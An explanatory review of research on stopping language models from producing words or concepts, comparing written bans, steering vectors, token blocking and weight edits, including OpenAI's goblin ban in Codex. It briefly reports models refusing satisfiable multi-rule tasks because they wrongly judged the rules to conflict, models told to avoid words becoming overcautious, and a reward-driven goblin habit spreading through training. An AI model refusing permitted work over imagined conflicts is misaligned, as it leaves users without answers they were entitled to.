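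HiDRA suppressed traits more strongly than the ordinary vectors. Its average trait score was 0.14 without a system prompt and 0.09 with a discouraging one, compared with 0.23 and 0.16 for the ordinary vectors. But in one test with a list of 4,096 numbers, steering against hallucination lowered the hallucination score from 0.29 to 0.00, and steering towards it also lowered the score, to 0.05. Steering that reduces a trait in both directions is probably disrupting the answer. HiDRA used a longer list for its main hallucination result, where steering towards hallucination raised the score to 0.35, so disruption may not explain that result. Still, without the probability of the other answer, a low score could mean either that the model rejects the trait or that it no longer answers the question.

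## Telling a model not to say a word

Steering vectors made from written bans tend to promote the banned word, so a ban in a prompt might sometimes backfire in the same way. *Semantic Gravity Wells*, a 2026 study by the independent researcher Shailesh Rana, tested this on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Naming the word sometimes made it more likely, but in most failures the ban had lowered the word's probability, though not enough to keep the model from using it.

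Developers often tell models what not to do. *Prompts in the Wild* (2026), a collection of prompts from software code, reports that about 31% contain at least one negative instruction, such as not to make answers too long.

### Semantic pressure

Each of Rana's 2,500 questions has an obvious one-word answer. Some are facts ("The capital of France is") and some are idioms with a word missing ("Spill the"). Others are common-sense statements, short descriptions or lines from surreal stories. To check that the answers were obvious, Rana had another language model answer each question without seeing the intended word, and kept only the questions where the model's answer matched that word.

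Qwen then answered two versions of every question. Both asked for exactly one English word, and one added a ban, such as "Do not use the word 'Paris' anywhere in your answer." Rana sampled 16 answers to each question with the ban, for a total of 40,000.

The study's main measure is semantic pressure, the probability that the model's first word would be the target word X if there were no ban:

P₀ = Σ P(v) × P(end | v)

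The sum runs over the spellings v of X, such as "Paris" and "PARIS". P(v) is the probability that the model writes that spelling, and P(end | v) is the probability that the word ends there, so that "Parisian" doesn't count as "Paris". P₁ is the same quantity with the ban in place, and P₀ − P₁ is how much the ban lowered it. The RePS suppression test lacked a baseline like P₀.

Violations became more common as pressure rose. Rana fitted this curve to the 40,000 samples:

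probability of a violation = σ(−2.95 + 2.76 P₀)

At P₀ = 0.1, the number in brackets is −2.67, which gives a violation rate of 6.5%. At P₀ = 0.9, it is −0.47, which gives 38.6%. The table compares the observed rates with the curve's value at the middle of each range.

| Semantic pressure | Questions | Observed violations | Curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 1,004 | 5.4% | 6.5% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 165 | 14.1% | 10.7% |
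| 0.4 to 0.6 | 146 | 21.4% | 17.2% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 282 | 21.9% | 26.5% |
| 0.8 to 1 | 903 | 43.9% | 38.6% |

The observed rates at the two ends are more extreme than the curve's midpoints, probably because Qwen was nearly certain to say the word on many questions and nearly certain not to on many others. The curve gives 5.0% at P₀ = 0 and 45.3% at P₀ = 1, closer to what Rana observed. The curve fits average violation rates much better than the rates for individual questions, which varied widely at the same pressure.

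The ban roughly halved the use of the banned words. The model still said them 44% of the time, but without the ban it would have said them at least 80% of the time. The task was also unusually hard, since the model had to answer in one word and the ban ruled out the best one. A model writing a paragraph about France can usually avoid the word "Paris".

### Weak suppression and backfiring

To study the failures, Rana looked at the answer Qwen gives to each question when it always picks the most probable next token. If this answer contained X despite the ban, the question counted as a failure. There were 624 failures and 1,876 successes.

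| Effect of the ban on the word's probability | Failures | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Lowered it by more than 0.1 | 39.9% | 54.1% |
| Lowered it by 0.1 or less, or left it unchanged | 32.9% | 33.1% |
| Raised it | 27.2% | 12.8% |

Among the failures, the first two rows show weak suppression, where the ban lowered the word's probability, or at least didn't raise it, but Qwen used the word anyway. The last row shows backfiring, where the ban raised the word's probability. The ban raised it in 170 failures and about 240 successes, or roughly one question in six, so Qwen still avoided the word on most of those questions. The failure rate was 41% when the ban raised the probability and 22% when it didn't.

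The ban's effect on the word's probability differed greatly between successes and failures. On high-pressure questions (P₀ of at least 0.8), the ban lowered the probability by 0.90 in successes and 0.19 in failures. On low-pressure questions (P₀ below 0.2), it lowered the probability by 0.02 in successes and raised it by 0.41 in failures.

Part of this gap follows from the definition of failure. Suppose two questions both have P₀ = 0.95, and the ban lowers the word's probability to 0.10 on one and 0.90 on the other. At 0.90 the word is still the most probable answer, so the second question counts as a failure, and the drop is only 0.05. Sorting questions by whether the word appears therefore also sorts them by how much the ban lowered its probability. Comparing questions with similar P₀, as Rana does, doesn't remove this problem.

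Rana acknowledges the overlap but argues that it doesn't explain the change of sign at low pressure. I think it explains much of the change, because a word that starts with a probability below 0.2 and ends up as the model's first choice has almost certainly become more probable. But the definition can't explain why this happened on 62 of the 1,004 low-pressure questions.

Averaging over both failures and successes avoids this problem. At high pressure, the ban lowered the word's probability by about 0.56 on average. At low pressure, when Qwen was unlikely to say the word anyway, the 62 large increases slightly outweighed the 942 small decreases, so the average probability rose by about 0.01. In these low-pressure cases, the ban occasionally put the word into an answer that would not otherwise have contained it.

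One possible reason is that the banned word in this test is always the right answer, or at least the one that another model thought best. On a low-pressure question, Qwen may often not have known or thought of that answer until the ban supplied it. Most bans in ordinary prompts don't give away the answer, so they may backfire less often. A third version of each question that mentioned X without forbidding it would have helped separate the effect of the mention from the effect of the ban.

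*Don't Think of the White Bear* (2025) also reports that telling a model not to say a word can make it more likely to say it, especially after distracting text. Rana suggests avoiding the name, for example by banning all cities instead of Paris, but hasn't tested whether this works.

### Where the ban takes effect

Qwen has 28 layers, numbered 0 to 27. Rana followed the banned word through them by converting the activation after each layer directly into word probabilities, much as Stolfo and colleagues did with their vectors.

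The word's probability stays near zero up to layer 21, with or without the ban, and then climbs on high-pressure questions. Without the ban, it gets about equally high on questions where the ban will fail (0.94) and where it will succeed (0.93). With the ban, it keeps rising in failures and ends at 0.86, while in successes it peaks around layer 25 and falls to 0.22. These figures cover only the word's first token, which other words can share, so they don't exactly match the drops of 0.19 and 0.90.

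Each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes the activation at the current token. Both add their output to the residual stream, so Rana could calculate how much each part contributed to the word's final score. Here are the average contributions at layer 27 on high-pressure questions with the ban:

| Outcome | Feed-forward network | Attention |
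|---|---|---|
| Failure | +12.43 | −0.78 |
| Success | +9.66 | −1.18 |

The feed-forward network promotes the banned word in both successes and failures, but more strongly in failures. The difference of 2.77 would multiply the word's odds against a rival with an unchanged score by about 16. The difference in attention's contribution, 0.40, would multiply them by only 1.5. Without the ban, each contribution is nearly the same in the two groups.

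The text of the ban can reach the place where the answer begins only through attention, so the feed-forward network's push must differ because of something that attention brought in, possibly several layers earlier. The result therefore doesn't mean that the feed-forward network alone determines whether the model follows the ban. Failures also have a higher score for the banned word by definition, so some part of the model had to contribute more to that score, and the calculation shows which part did.

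Rana then tried to change the outcome with activation patching, which replaces an activation from one run with the corresponding activation from another. The procedure has three steps:

1. Run a question with and without the ban, and save the activation after every layer at the position where the answer begins.
2. Run the version with the ban again, but replace the activation after one layer with the saved one from the version without it.
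3. Measure how much the word's probability changes, and repeat for every layer.

Rana patched activations on 250 questions, 50 from each range of pressure. Replacing the activation after any of layers 0 to 17 changed the word's probability by less than 0.01. In successes, replacing it after later layers raised the probability, by 0.24 at layer 26 and 0.38 at layer 27. In failures, later replacements lowered it by up to 0.15, at layer 24. Replacing only the attention output at a single layer never changed the probability by more than 0.10.

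Replacing the output of layer 27 necessarily restores the answer the model gives without the ban, because only the conversion to word probabilities comes after that layer. The more informative results from earlier layers suggest that the ban's effect on the answer position builds up from about layer 18. They can't show where the model first interprets the ban, because later layers can still read it from its own position in the prompt.

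When the ban failed, the effect was almost at full strength by layers 22 to 24, whereas when it succeeded, the suppression came mostly from the last two layers. Perhaps the mention of the word affects the answer first, and the instruction to leave it out takes effect later or not at all. This would fit the simplified picture of a ban as a mention plus an instruction.

The patched failures aren't typical, however. Rana drew equally from all five ranges of pressure, while 438 of the 624 failures were at high pressure, where the ban usually lowered the word's probability. The experiment therefore overrepresents backfiring compared with the full set of questions.

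### An attention pattern that explains nothing

Qwen often attends more to a banned word, such as "Paris", than to the words "Do not", but this can't explain why some bans fail. Rana measured how much attention the answer position gave to each, and the banned word received more in 90% of failures and 93% of successes. Qwen normally attends to the instruction this way, whether or not the ban works.

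The first version of the paper sorted failures by signatures like this one without checking how often those signatures occurred in successes. Rana has since corrected that and several other errors, including one that let earlier patches contaminate later ones, and has rerun all the experiments. In the current version, an increase in the word's probability is the only tested signature that is more common in failures than in successes.

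The study tested one model with 7 billion parameters, one wording of the ban and one-word answers. It did not test steering. Steering would avoid any backfiring caused by mentioning the banned word, but weak suppression was the larger problem, and a steering vector can also be too weak.

### A ban, a vector and a blocked word

Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Say It!*, used the party game Taboo to compare bans with steering. In Taboo, a player describes a word without using the related words printed on a card. Gemma-3-4B wrote descriptions of up to 30 words for 194 Italian cards. A description broke the rules if it used a forbidden word or another word with the same root.

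To steer the model, they picked a sparse autoencoder feature for each forbidden word. They ran the model on the Italian for "The forbidden word is" followed by that word, and chose the feature that responded most strongly to it. Then they averaged the feature directions for each card and pushed the activation away from that average at layer 29. The steered model received no list of forbidden words.

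They also tried blocking the words as the model wrote. One version blocked every token that might begin a forbidden word, and the other let the model complete a forbidden word, then went back and made it choose again.

| Control | Descriptions that obeyed the rules |
|---|---|
| None | 34.0% |
| Steering | 55.7% |
| Written ban | 91.2% |
| Blocking completed words | 96.4% |
| Blocking tokens in advance | 98.5% |

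Here the unmodified model broke the rules on two cards out of three, so there were many violations to suppress. The written ban removed 87% of them, while steering removed only 33%.

But this was a weak form of steering. Sparse autoencoder features also did poorly on AxBench, and the feature that responds most strongly to a word may not be specific to that word. Averaging also weakens the steering against each word, since each word's direction makes up only a fifth of the average when a card has five forbidden words. A vector made from instructions to use each word, which worked best for Stolfo and colleagues, might have done much better.

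Human players guessed the target from 23% of the descriptions written by models told to avoid certain words (15 of 64), 31% of those produced with steering (9 of 29) and 38% of those produced with words blocked (24 of 63). Candussio and colleagues suggest that a model told to avoid certain words becomes overcautious and gives too little information. However, the differences could easily be due to chance, and the figures pool descriptions from different models.

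Reasoning before answering made bans more effective. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b followed the written ban on 97.4% of cards when it reasoned first and on 72.2% when it didn't. A model that drafts an answer in its reasoning can remove the forbidden word before the final version. Qwen couldn't do this on Rana's questions because its first word was the answer.

### How well newer models obey

Models now rarely use a banned word when the ban is their only rule. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) tested 15 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude 4.7 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each prompt gave a topic and one to twelve rules, and a program checked the answer against every rule. The models obeyed a ban on a particular word about 98% of the time when it was the only rule, and 87.4% of the time when there were eight or more rules.

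The benchmark also has rules that require words, which allows a comparison between the two directions:

| Rule | Obeyed when alone | Obeyed on average with 1 to 12 rules |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out a given word | 98% | 90% |
| Include all of the given words | 98% | 80% |
| Use no digits | 99% | 83% |
| Leave out a given letter | 47% | 51% |

When other rules compete, models appear to keep following a ban on one word better than a requirement to include several. One reason is that a bad answer can still satisfy a ban. If a model refuses to answer because it thinks the rules conflict, its refusal will usually contain neither the banned word nor the required ones, so it satisfies the ban but not the requirement. Some models refused often. Refusals made up about half of GPT-5.2's and GPT-5.4 Pro's failures on tasks where all the rules could be satisfied.

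The ban on a letter is much harder to follow because almost any sentence might break it. Vasileva doesn't report how often the banned words would have appeared without the ban, but an arbitrary word is usually easy to leave out of a short essay, and most of these words were probably unlikely to appear anyway. Vasileva's models were also newer and usually much larger than Rana's, so the 98% success rate is compatible with Rana's much higher failure rates.

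*Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* (2026) reports that models followed more than 99% of rules that matched their usual way of writing code. Compliance was 9.3 percentage points lower for rules that went against it, such as web page styling rules where the model has a strong default. The paper suggests that "use X" is easier to follow than "do not use Y" because the second requires the model to suppress something it was about to do.

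Negative wording may matter less than it seems to. *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (2026) compared several ways of asking a model for an exact count. One version using "avoid" reduced compliance by 20.5 percentage points compared with a positive instruction, but another did nearly as well as the positive one. Some of the difference came from sentence structure. In a follow-up on nine models, moving the target later in a positive instruction reduced compliance by 18.2 points, and the worst "avoid" version was only 2.9 points below that. When a study compares only one ban with one positive instruction, the effect of clumsy phrasing can therefore look like an effect of negation. These instructions concern counting, though, so the results provide little evidence about whether naming a word makes a model more likely to say it.

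In *Verbal tics in frontier language models*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed evidence available by 1 October 2026 on stock phrases and other habits in recent models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. They found many complaints and some praise, but few comparable measurements. They also warn that a list of banned phrases can change a model's wording without changing its judgment.

### Never talk about goblins

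In April 2026, OpenAI's standing instructions for GPT-5.5 in Codex, its coding agent, included a ban of this kind: "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons, or other animals or creatures". The same sentence made an exception when the creatures were clearly relevant to the user's request. Willison (2026) quoted the line on 28 April, and Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* reported that it appeared twice in the prompt.

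The next day, OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explained the habit behind it. After the release of GPT-5.1, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175%. OpenAI traced this to a training reward for a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined, answers mentioning goblins or gremlins tended to receive a higher reward than other answers to the same problem. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, so its rate of mentions per response was nearly 80 times the rate elsewhere in ChatGPT.

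The habit then spread to answers without that personality. OpenAI thinks reusing the model's own answers as training data helped it spread, and found many examples mentioning goblins and gremlins in the data used to fine-tune GPT-5.5.

OpenAI retired the personality in March, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so OpenAI added the written ban to Codex as a stopgap. The ban applied only where Codex supplied it, while the changes to training were meant to keep later models from acquiring the habit.

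OpenAI hasn't published a measurement of how well the ban worked. Its charts show how often goblins and gremlins appeared in its products over time, and it gives users a command that removes the ban, but it doesn't compare GPT-5.5's answers with and without the ban.

The blog post *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* comes closest, with an informal test. It asked several GPT models the same questions ten times with no system prompt and ten times with the full Codex prompt, which includes the ban on "goblin". When asked for a favourite word beginning with "g" and ending with "n", GPT-5.2 answered "goblin" eight times without the prompt and never with it. When asked for a creature beginning with "g", GPT-5.4 never answered "goblin" without the prompt but did so three times with it. That could mean the ban backfired, but a difference of three answers in ten could also be chance, and the Codex prompt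 contains far more than the ban.

GPT-5.5, the model for which OpenAI wrote the ban, never answered either question with "goblin" under either condition, so these results can't show whether the ban works. Arena, a site where users compare models, said that GPT-5.5 did use such words on the site, where no instruction prohibited them. Measuring the ban's effect would require running GPT-5.5 on tasks that elicit the word, such as long coding sessions, with the full prompt and again with only that line removed.

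## Whether a forbidden concept stays active inside the model

The idea that a ban can bring the forbidden thing to mind comes from psychology. In *Paradoxical Effects of Thought Suppression* (1987), Wegner, Schneider and colleagues asked 34 students to say whatever came into their heads for five minutes while trying not to think of a white bear, and to ring a bell whenever they thought of one. The students reported the bear more than once a minute. Wegner later proposed, in *Ironic processes of mental control* (1994), that suppressing a thought takes two processes. One looks for something else to think about, and the other checks whether the unwanted thought has come back. The check keeps the thought available and can take over when the person has little attention to spare.

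The ban on white bears partly worked. The students reported the bear 6.8 times on average while suppressing it and 19.2 times when asked to think of it. But students who had first suppressed the thought and were then asked to think of the bear reported it about 22 times, compared with about 16 for students asked to think of it from the start. Psychologists call this delayed increase rebound. *Ironic Effects of Thought Suppression* (Wang, Hagger and Chatzisarantis, 2020) combined 31 studies and found rebound whether or not people had another task to do, but an immediate increase only when they did. However, rebound may not be real, because it stops being statistically significant after a correction for bias in small studies (Niczyporuk, 2025, *The effectiveness and adaptiveness of suppressing unwanted thoughts*). The finding that suppression works while it lasts remains significant after the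 correction.

A forbidden concept could stay active inside a language model in a weak or a strong sense. In the weak sense, the concept persists, meaning that it is more active after the ban than if nobody had mentioned it. In the strong sense, the ban backfires, making the concept more active than if it had been mentioned without being forbidden.

### ReboundBench

In *Don't Think of the White Bear*, Mann, Saxena and colleagues look for ironic rebound in nine open models, from GPT-2 Small to OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. Their benchmark, ReboundBench, has about 5,000 prompts, each with a topic, a ban and some distracting text. In one prompt, the topic is farm animals, the banned word is "sheep" and the distracting text is a sentence about cows and pigs.

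The distracting text stands in for the second task in the human studies. It is up to 1,024 tokens long and comes in three kinds: related sentences that avoid the forbidden word, grammatical filler with little content, and repetition of the surrounding text. The researchers measure only the probability that the next token is the forbidden word, without having the models write answers.

Let ℓ be the length of the distracting text, ranked from 0 for the shortest to 1 for the longest. Rebound is then

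log₂ p(word | ℓ) − average of log₂ p(word) over texts with ℓ ≥ 0.95

A rebound of 1 bit means the word is twice as probable as it is after the longest texts, and a rebound of 3 bits means it is eight times as probable. The table shows the average rebound over all lengths, with negative values counted as zero.

| Model | Related text | Filler | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 1.73 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
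| LFM2-350M | 2.09 | 2.49 | 0.38 |
| Pythia-410M | 2.89 | 1.62 | 0.21 |
| Bloom-560M | 4.26 | 0.88 | 4.35 |
| OPT-2.7B | 3.61 | 3.50 | 1.49 |
| Llama-3-8B | 2.83 | 2.58 | 0.31 |
| Qwen3-14B | 2.33 | 3.64 | 2.35 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 4.06 | 3.80 | 3.00 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.00 |

Mann and colleagues conclude that related text causes the strongest rebound and that repetition helps suppression. This is true on average, but related text caused the largest rebound in only five of the nine models, and repetition caused the smallest in six. Peak rebound was much higher than these averages. On Llama-3-8B, it reached 13.2 bits with related text, making the word roughly 9,000 times as probable as at baseline, and 5.9 bits with repetition, making it roughly 60 times as probable. A word that was rare enough at baseline could still be very unlikely to appear after a 9,000-fold increase.

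They also conclude that longer distracting text strengthens rebound, but their figures suggest the opposite. On every model except GPT-OSS-20B, rebound fell to half its peak within the shortest quarter of the texts. It also has to average zero for the longest texts, because those are the baseline.

This baseline makes it hard to tell whether the ban did anything. A word usually becomes more probable just after it has appeared, and the effect fades as other text follows. A prompt that remarked on how common sheep are might therefore produce the same decline. Mann and colleagues define a second score that compares each prompt with one that omits the ban, but their model-by-model results use the length baseline. The second score would not separate the effect of the ban from the effect of mentioning the word either, because removing the ban also removes the word.

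Five of the models (GPT-2 Small, Pythia, Bloom, OPT and GPT-NeoX) are also base models, trained to continue text rather than to follow instructions, so a ban on sheep may affect them much like any other sentence about sheep. This can't fully explain the rebound, since Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-14B were trained to follow instructions and still showed it clearly.

To find which parts of the model are responsible, the researchers disabled the attention heads of Llama-3-8B one at a time. Each attention layer has several heads that work in parallel, each bringing in different information from earlier tokens. About 27% of the heads made the forbidden word more probable, 30% made it less probable, and the rest had little effect. Of more than 1,000 heads, 15 to 20 accounted for at least 80% of the total effect. Heads in the first eight layers mostly suppressed the word, while the heads that raised its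 probability most were in layers 12 to 17.

### What a classifier can recover

Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, study the model's activations instead of its next word. They chose 17 concepts, including white bears, knives and passwords, and wrote eight requests for each. Llama-3.1-8B received every request in five versions. For a request to describe an arctic environment, they were:

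- **Absent:** no added instruction.
- **Mentioned:** "Include white bear in the description."
- **Forbidden:** "Do not mention white bear."
- **Forbidden by description:** an instruction not to mention or allude to a large white mammal living in arctic regions.
- **Unrelated ban:** "Do not mention flowers."

For each concept and layer, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that computes σ(w·h + b) from the activation h. It learns w and b from sentences that contain the concept and similar sentences that don't. The result is a score between 0 and 1 for how clearly the concept can be recovered. Here are the average scores at the tokens associated with the concept:

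| Layer | Absent | Forbidden | Mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.07 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| 8 | 0.16 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| 16 | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| 32 | 0.26 | 0.85 | 0.87 |

After the first few layers, the concept is easiest to recover when the prompt asks for it, slightly harder when the prompt forbids it, and much harder when the prompt doesn't mention it. At layer 16, forbidding the concept removes only about a tenth of the difference that mentioning it makes.

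These scores are not very surprising, because the activation at the word "bear" should encode a bear regardless of the rest of the sentence. The last token of the prompt is more informative. At that token, the forbidden concept is easy to recover in the first few layers and then fades, while the mentioned concept stays recoverable through the later layers.

At the last token in layer 3, the probe probably does not track the concept well, since its average score is 0.39 when the concept is absent and 0.37 when it is mentioned. The score is 0.67 when the concept is forbidden, which looks as if the ban backfired. The wording may also affect this result, since the ban ends with "white bear" while the other instruction continues with "in the description".

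The concept also remains recoverable when the ban only describes it. Ramnauth and Scassellati tested this on three models, averaging the activations over the whole text:

| Model | Absent | Forbidden by description | Mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.14 | 0.55 | 0.77 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.09 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| Gemma-7B | 0.13 | 0.54 | 0.71 |

Leaving the concept's name out of a ban, as Rana suggests in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, therefore doesn't keep the concept out of the model's activations. This is expected if the ban still describes the concept well enough for the model to identify what to avoid.

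Ramnauth and Scassellati conclude that their results support persistence but not the strong version of the white-bear effect, in which a forbidden concept would be easier to recover than a mentioned one. Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Did I See It or Think It?*, report the same order in a more tightly controlled experiment. Gemma-3-27B wrote a fixed sentence about a picture while prompted either to imagine some other object or not to think about it. Both prompts named the object, and the output was identical. In layers 37 to 61, the activations were closer to the object's direction under the "imagine" prompt than under the prohibition for 95% to 99% of the 150 objects.

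Neither comparison completely rules out that a ban backfires, because both studies compared a ban with a request for the concept. A request to include white bears should activate the concept more than a passing remark about them. A ban might still activate it more than the passing remark, but neither study tested that.

### Comparing the two white-bear studies

Mann and colleagues measure how likely the model is to write the word next, while Ramnauth and Scassellati measure how much information about the concept an outside classifier can find. The results are compatible because a ban can leave a lasting trace of the concept in the activations while raising the word's probability only briefly.

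Neither study tests for rebound in Wegner's sense, which occurs after suppression ends. In both, the researchers measure while the ban is still in force, so an increase would correspond to the immediate effect that psychologists have mostly found in people doing a second task at the same time. To test for the delayed effect, researchers would have to lift the ban later in the conversation and check whether the model then brings up the concept more often than if nobody had forbidden it.

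Both studies point to attention heads in the middle layers of closely related Llama models. Ramnauth and Scassellati found that total attention to the concept's tokens was slightly lower under a ban than under a request. But some heads attended to them more under the ban, and the ten with the largest increases were all in layers 8 to 15. The strongest heads in Mann and colleagues' experiment were in layers 8 to 17 and included both amplifiers and suppressors. Extra attention to a forbidden concept could therefore help the model either avoid it or write it. Ramnauth and Scassellati didn't disable the heads to test which effect they had.

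### A trace that may not affect the answer

A probe can detect information that the model never uses. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) reports what may be an example in Anthropic's Claude models. The models were told to write a given sentence while either thinking or not thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". In most models, the activations represented that word more strongly than other unrelated words, even when the instruction was not to think about it. In Claude Opus 4.1, this difference had disappeared by the last layer, so the word had effectively no influence on what the model wrote. In the older Claude 3 models, the difference was still present at the last layer.

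Ramnauth and Scassellati looked for an influence on the answers by measuring how close their meaning was to the concept.

| Prompt | Similarity to the concept | Answers naming the concept |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | 0.275 | 10.0% |
| Forbidden | 0.284 | 0% |
| Unrelated ban | 0.299 | 12.3% |
| Mentioned | 0.395 | 48.3% |

The paper interprets the small rise from 0.275 to 0.284 as leakage. For example, when told not to mention self-harm, the model often wrote about crisis management and safety planning instead. But banning something unrelated brought the answers even closer to the original concept, so the rise may not depend on which concept was banned.

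The 0% is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Ramnauth and Scassellati excluded answers that used the forbidden concept. The "forbidden" row covers 375 answers, while the other three rows cover 408 each. If the 33 missing answers are the excluded ones, the model broke the ban about 8% of the time, not much less than the 10% rate with no instruction. Excluding answers that used the concept also lowers the similarity score in that row, which makes the comparison with the unrelated ban less reliable.

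Some trace of the concept may be necessary for the ban to work. To obey a ban on white bears, the model has to distinguish a white bear from a seal while it is writing, so it needs some representation of white bears. The trace alone therefore doesn't mean the ban is failing. It would be a problem if it made the concept more likely to appear in the answer or made the ban easier for a user to undo, but neither white-bear study shows either effect.

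### What this means for steering

Neither study tested steering as a remedy. Mann and colleagues suggest editing the few heads that amplify the forbidden word, but they disabled heads only to measure the heads' effects. Ramnauth and Scassellati mention steering as a way to find out whether the trace influences the answer and leave it to future work.

Steering has the advantage of keeping the concept's name and description out of the prompt, and the Taboo experiment by Candussio and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much this could help. With Gemma-3-4B as the guesser, the right word was among its ten most likely guesses for 21.1% of the steered descriptions and 11.3% of those written under a ban. Candussio and colleagues think steering leaves the model with the associations it needs for a good description. A simpler explanation is that the steered descriptions used forbidden words more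 often, which made the right word easier to guess.

The advantage also disappears if the concept is already in the conversation, as it was in the RePS suppression test. Keeping the name out of the prompt matters most when nobody else has mentioned the concept, but then the model is usually unlikely to bring it up anyway.

Developers can also combine a ban with steering, but if the model relies on its representation of white bears to obey the ban, deleting that representation could make the ban less effective. The word-exclusion experiments are somewhat reassuring, because subtracting a word's vector generally helped even when the prompt also banned the word. However, none of these studies tested complete deletion together with a ban.

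Steering could lower a concept's probe score without removing the concept's influence on what the model writes. The linear probes on AxBench detected concepts well but steered badly, so the direction a probe uses to detect a concept may not be the one the model uses when it writes. Researchers would have to check the model's answers as well as its activations.

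## How much suppression is only damage

When a steered model leaves a concept out of its answer, steering may have removed the concept, or it may have broken the computation that would have produced the answer. Successful elicitation is less ambiguous, because a damaged model is unlikely to mention the Golden Gate Bridge by accident. It is ambiguous mainly when the target itself resembles damage, as hallucination does.

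### Swapping one capital for another

Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, tested suppression and elicitation together by trying to replace one fact with another. They gave Gemma-2-2B prompts such as "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" and edited its features so that it would name a different state's capital. The procedure has four steps:

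1. Build an attribution graph, a map of how strongly each active feature influences the other features and the answer. The Dallas graph has 1,182 features.
2. Record each feature's activity on four or five related prompts, and label it accordingly. A feature that always peaks on "Texas" gets the label "Texas", and one that peaks just before "Austin" gets the label "Say (Austin)".
3. Add −2 times the contribution of the features for the original city, state and capital, and 20 times the contribution of the features for the new ones.
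4. Check whether the original answer has disappeared and whether the target answer has appeared.

They did the same for authors of books, founders of companies and first names of painters.

For each swap, they also drew three random sets of features from outside all the labelled groups. Each set had the same number of features in each layer as the labelled set and received the same multipliers, −2 and 20.

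| Domain | Labelled: original gone | Labelled: target appears | Random: original gone | Random: target appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US state capitals | 92.8% | 31.4% | 83.4% | 4.6% |
| Book authors | 64.4% | 6.7% | 88.1% | 0.0% |
| Company founders | 64.4% | 23.5% | 87.4% | 0.5% |
| Painters' first names | 37.8% | 4.4% | 74.4% | 0.0% |

The random features removed the original answer in 74% to 88% of cases but almost never produced the target. In three of the four domains, they removed the original answer more often than the labelled features did. A test of suppression alone would have made the labels look useless.

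The 4.6% for state capitals is probably too high. Elsewhere the paper reports 0.2% for random features at the default strength. Taking the best result for each pair across the three random sets and several strengths gives only 0.7%, which would be impossible if a single set averaged 4.6%.

Labelled features did better when Birardi and Paulo chose them more carefully. Leaving out the city features raised the share of swaps that reached the target capital from 31.5% in that comparison to 43.6%. Picking the best combination and strength for each pair raised it to 72.8%, but this required seeing the results first. Features chosen for their influence on the answer, regardless of label, reached the target in only 4.2% of swaps.

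### Coverage or disruption?

Birardi and Paulo argue that the difference arises because suppression requires coverage while targeting requires specificity. Turning down a feature weakens its contribution whatever it represents, so turning down any set that includes the features behind the original answer will remove that answer. To produce the target, the amplified features have to be specific to that answer and raise its score above every other answer's.

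The results support the claim about targeting, but coverage doesn't explain the suppression very well. The random features came from outside the labelled groups, so they should have covered the original answer's features less well than the labelled sets did, yet they usually suppressed the answer more. Suppression seems to require only enough disruption.

Much of that disruption may have come from the features that Birardi and Paulo amplified. Multiplying even the right features by 20 can break the output. When the target was Oklahoma City, the model often began its answer with "AddTagHelper", a fragment of programming code. Reducing the multiplier to 5 produced the target in 37 of 42 such cases. The table therefore can't show how often turning down random features would by itself remove an answer.

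Suppression is also more likely than elicitation to succeed by chance. If steering made the model name one of the 50 state capitals at random, the model would avoid the original capital 98% of the time and name the target 2% of the time. The suppression figures also lack a baseline from the unmodified model, which often didn't rank the correct capital first for states such as Nevada and Maine.

Whether suppression is easier than elicitation therefore depends on what counts as suppression. Removing an answer is easier than producing a particular new one. In 63.3% of the labelled swaps between state capitals, the original answer disappeared but the target didn't replace it, and the model wrote something generic or incoherent instead. But a developer who wants the bridge left out of a day trip still wants a good plan for the day, so the model has to produce a specific answer in that case too.

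### Gradient atoms

*Gradient Atoms* (Rosser, 2026) also concludes that suppression appears easier than amplification. The experiment edits the model's weights rather than its activations, so it isn't strictly steering, but the same question about damage applies.

Rosser fine-tuned Gemma-3 4B on 5,000 examples and calculated each example's gradient, which gives the change in the weights that would most improve the model's answer to it. Rosser then broke these gradients down into 500 recurring components, called atoms, and tested five of them by adding each to the weights and subtracting it, at five strengths in each direction. Each behaviour had its own 100 test questions, about 60 of which invited the behaviour. The table shows how often each behaviour appeared before any edit, and its highest and lowest rates across all ten settings.

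| Behaviour | Baseline | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulleted lists | 33% | 94% | 0% |
| Code | 42% | 58% | 28% |
| Yes/no answers | 39% | 51% | 0% |
| Asking for missing input | 50% | 55% | 0% |
| Numbered lists | 58% | 59% | 8% |

All five atoms could suppress their behaviour, but Rosser counts only two, those for bulleted lists and code, as amplifying it substantially. Rosser also states that all five suppressed their behaviour to near zero, but code fell only to 28%. Code rose about as much when amplified as it fell when suppressed.

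Numbered lists had little room to increase because the model already used them in 58% of answers, close to the share of questions that suited them. Increasing them further would have meant using them in answers that didn't need a list, as happened with bulleted lists.

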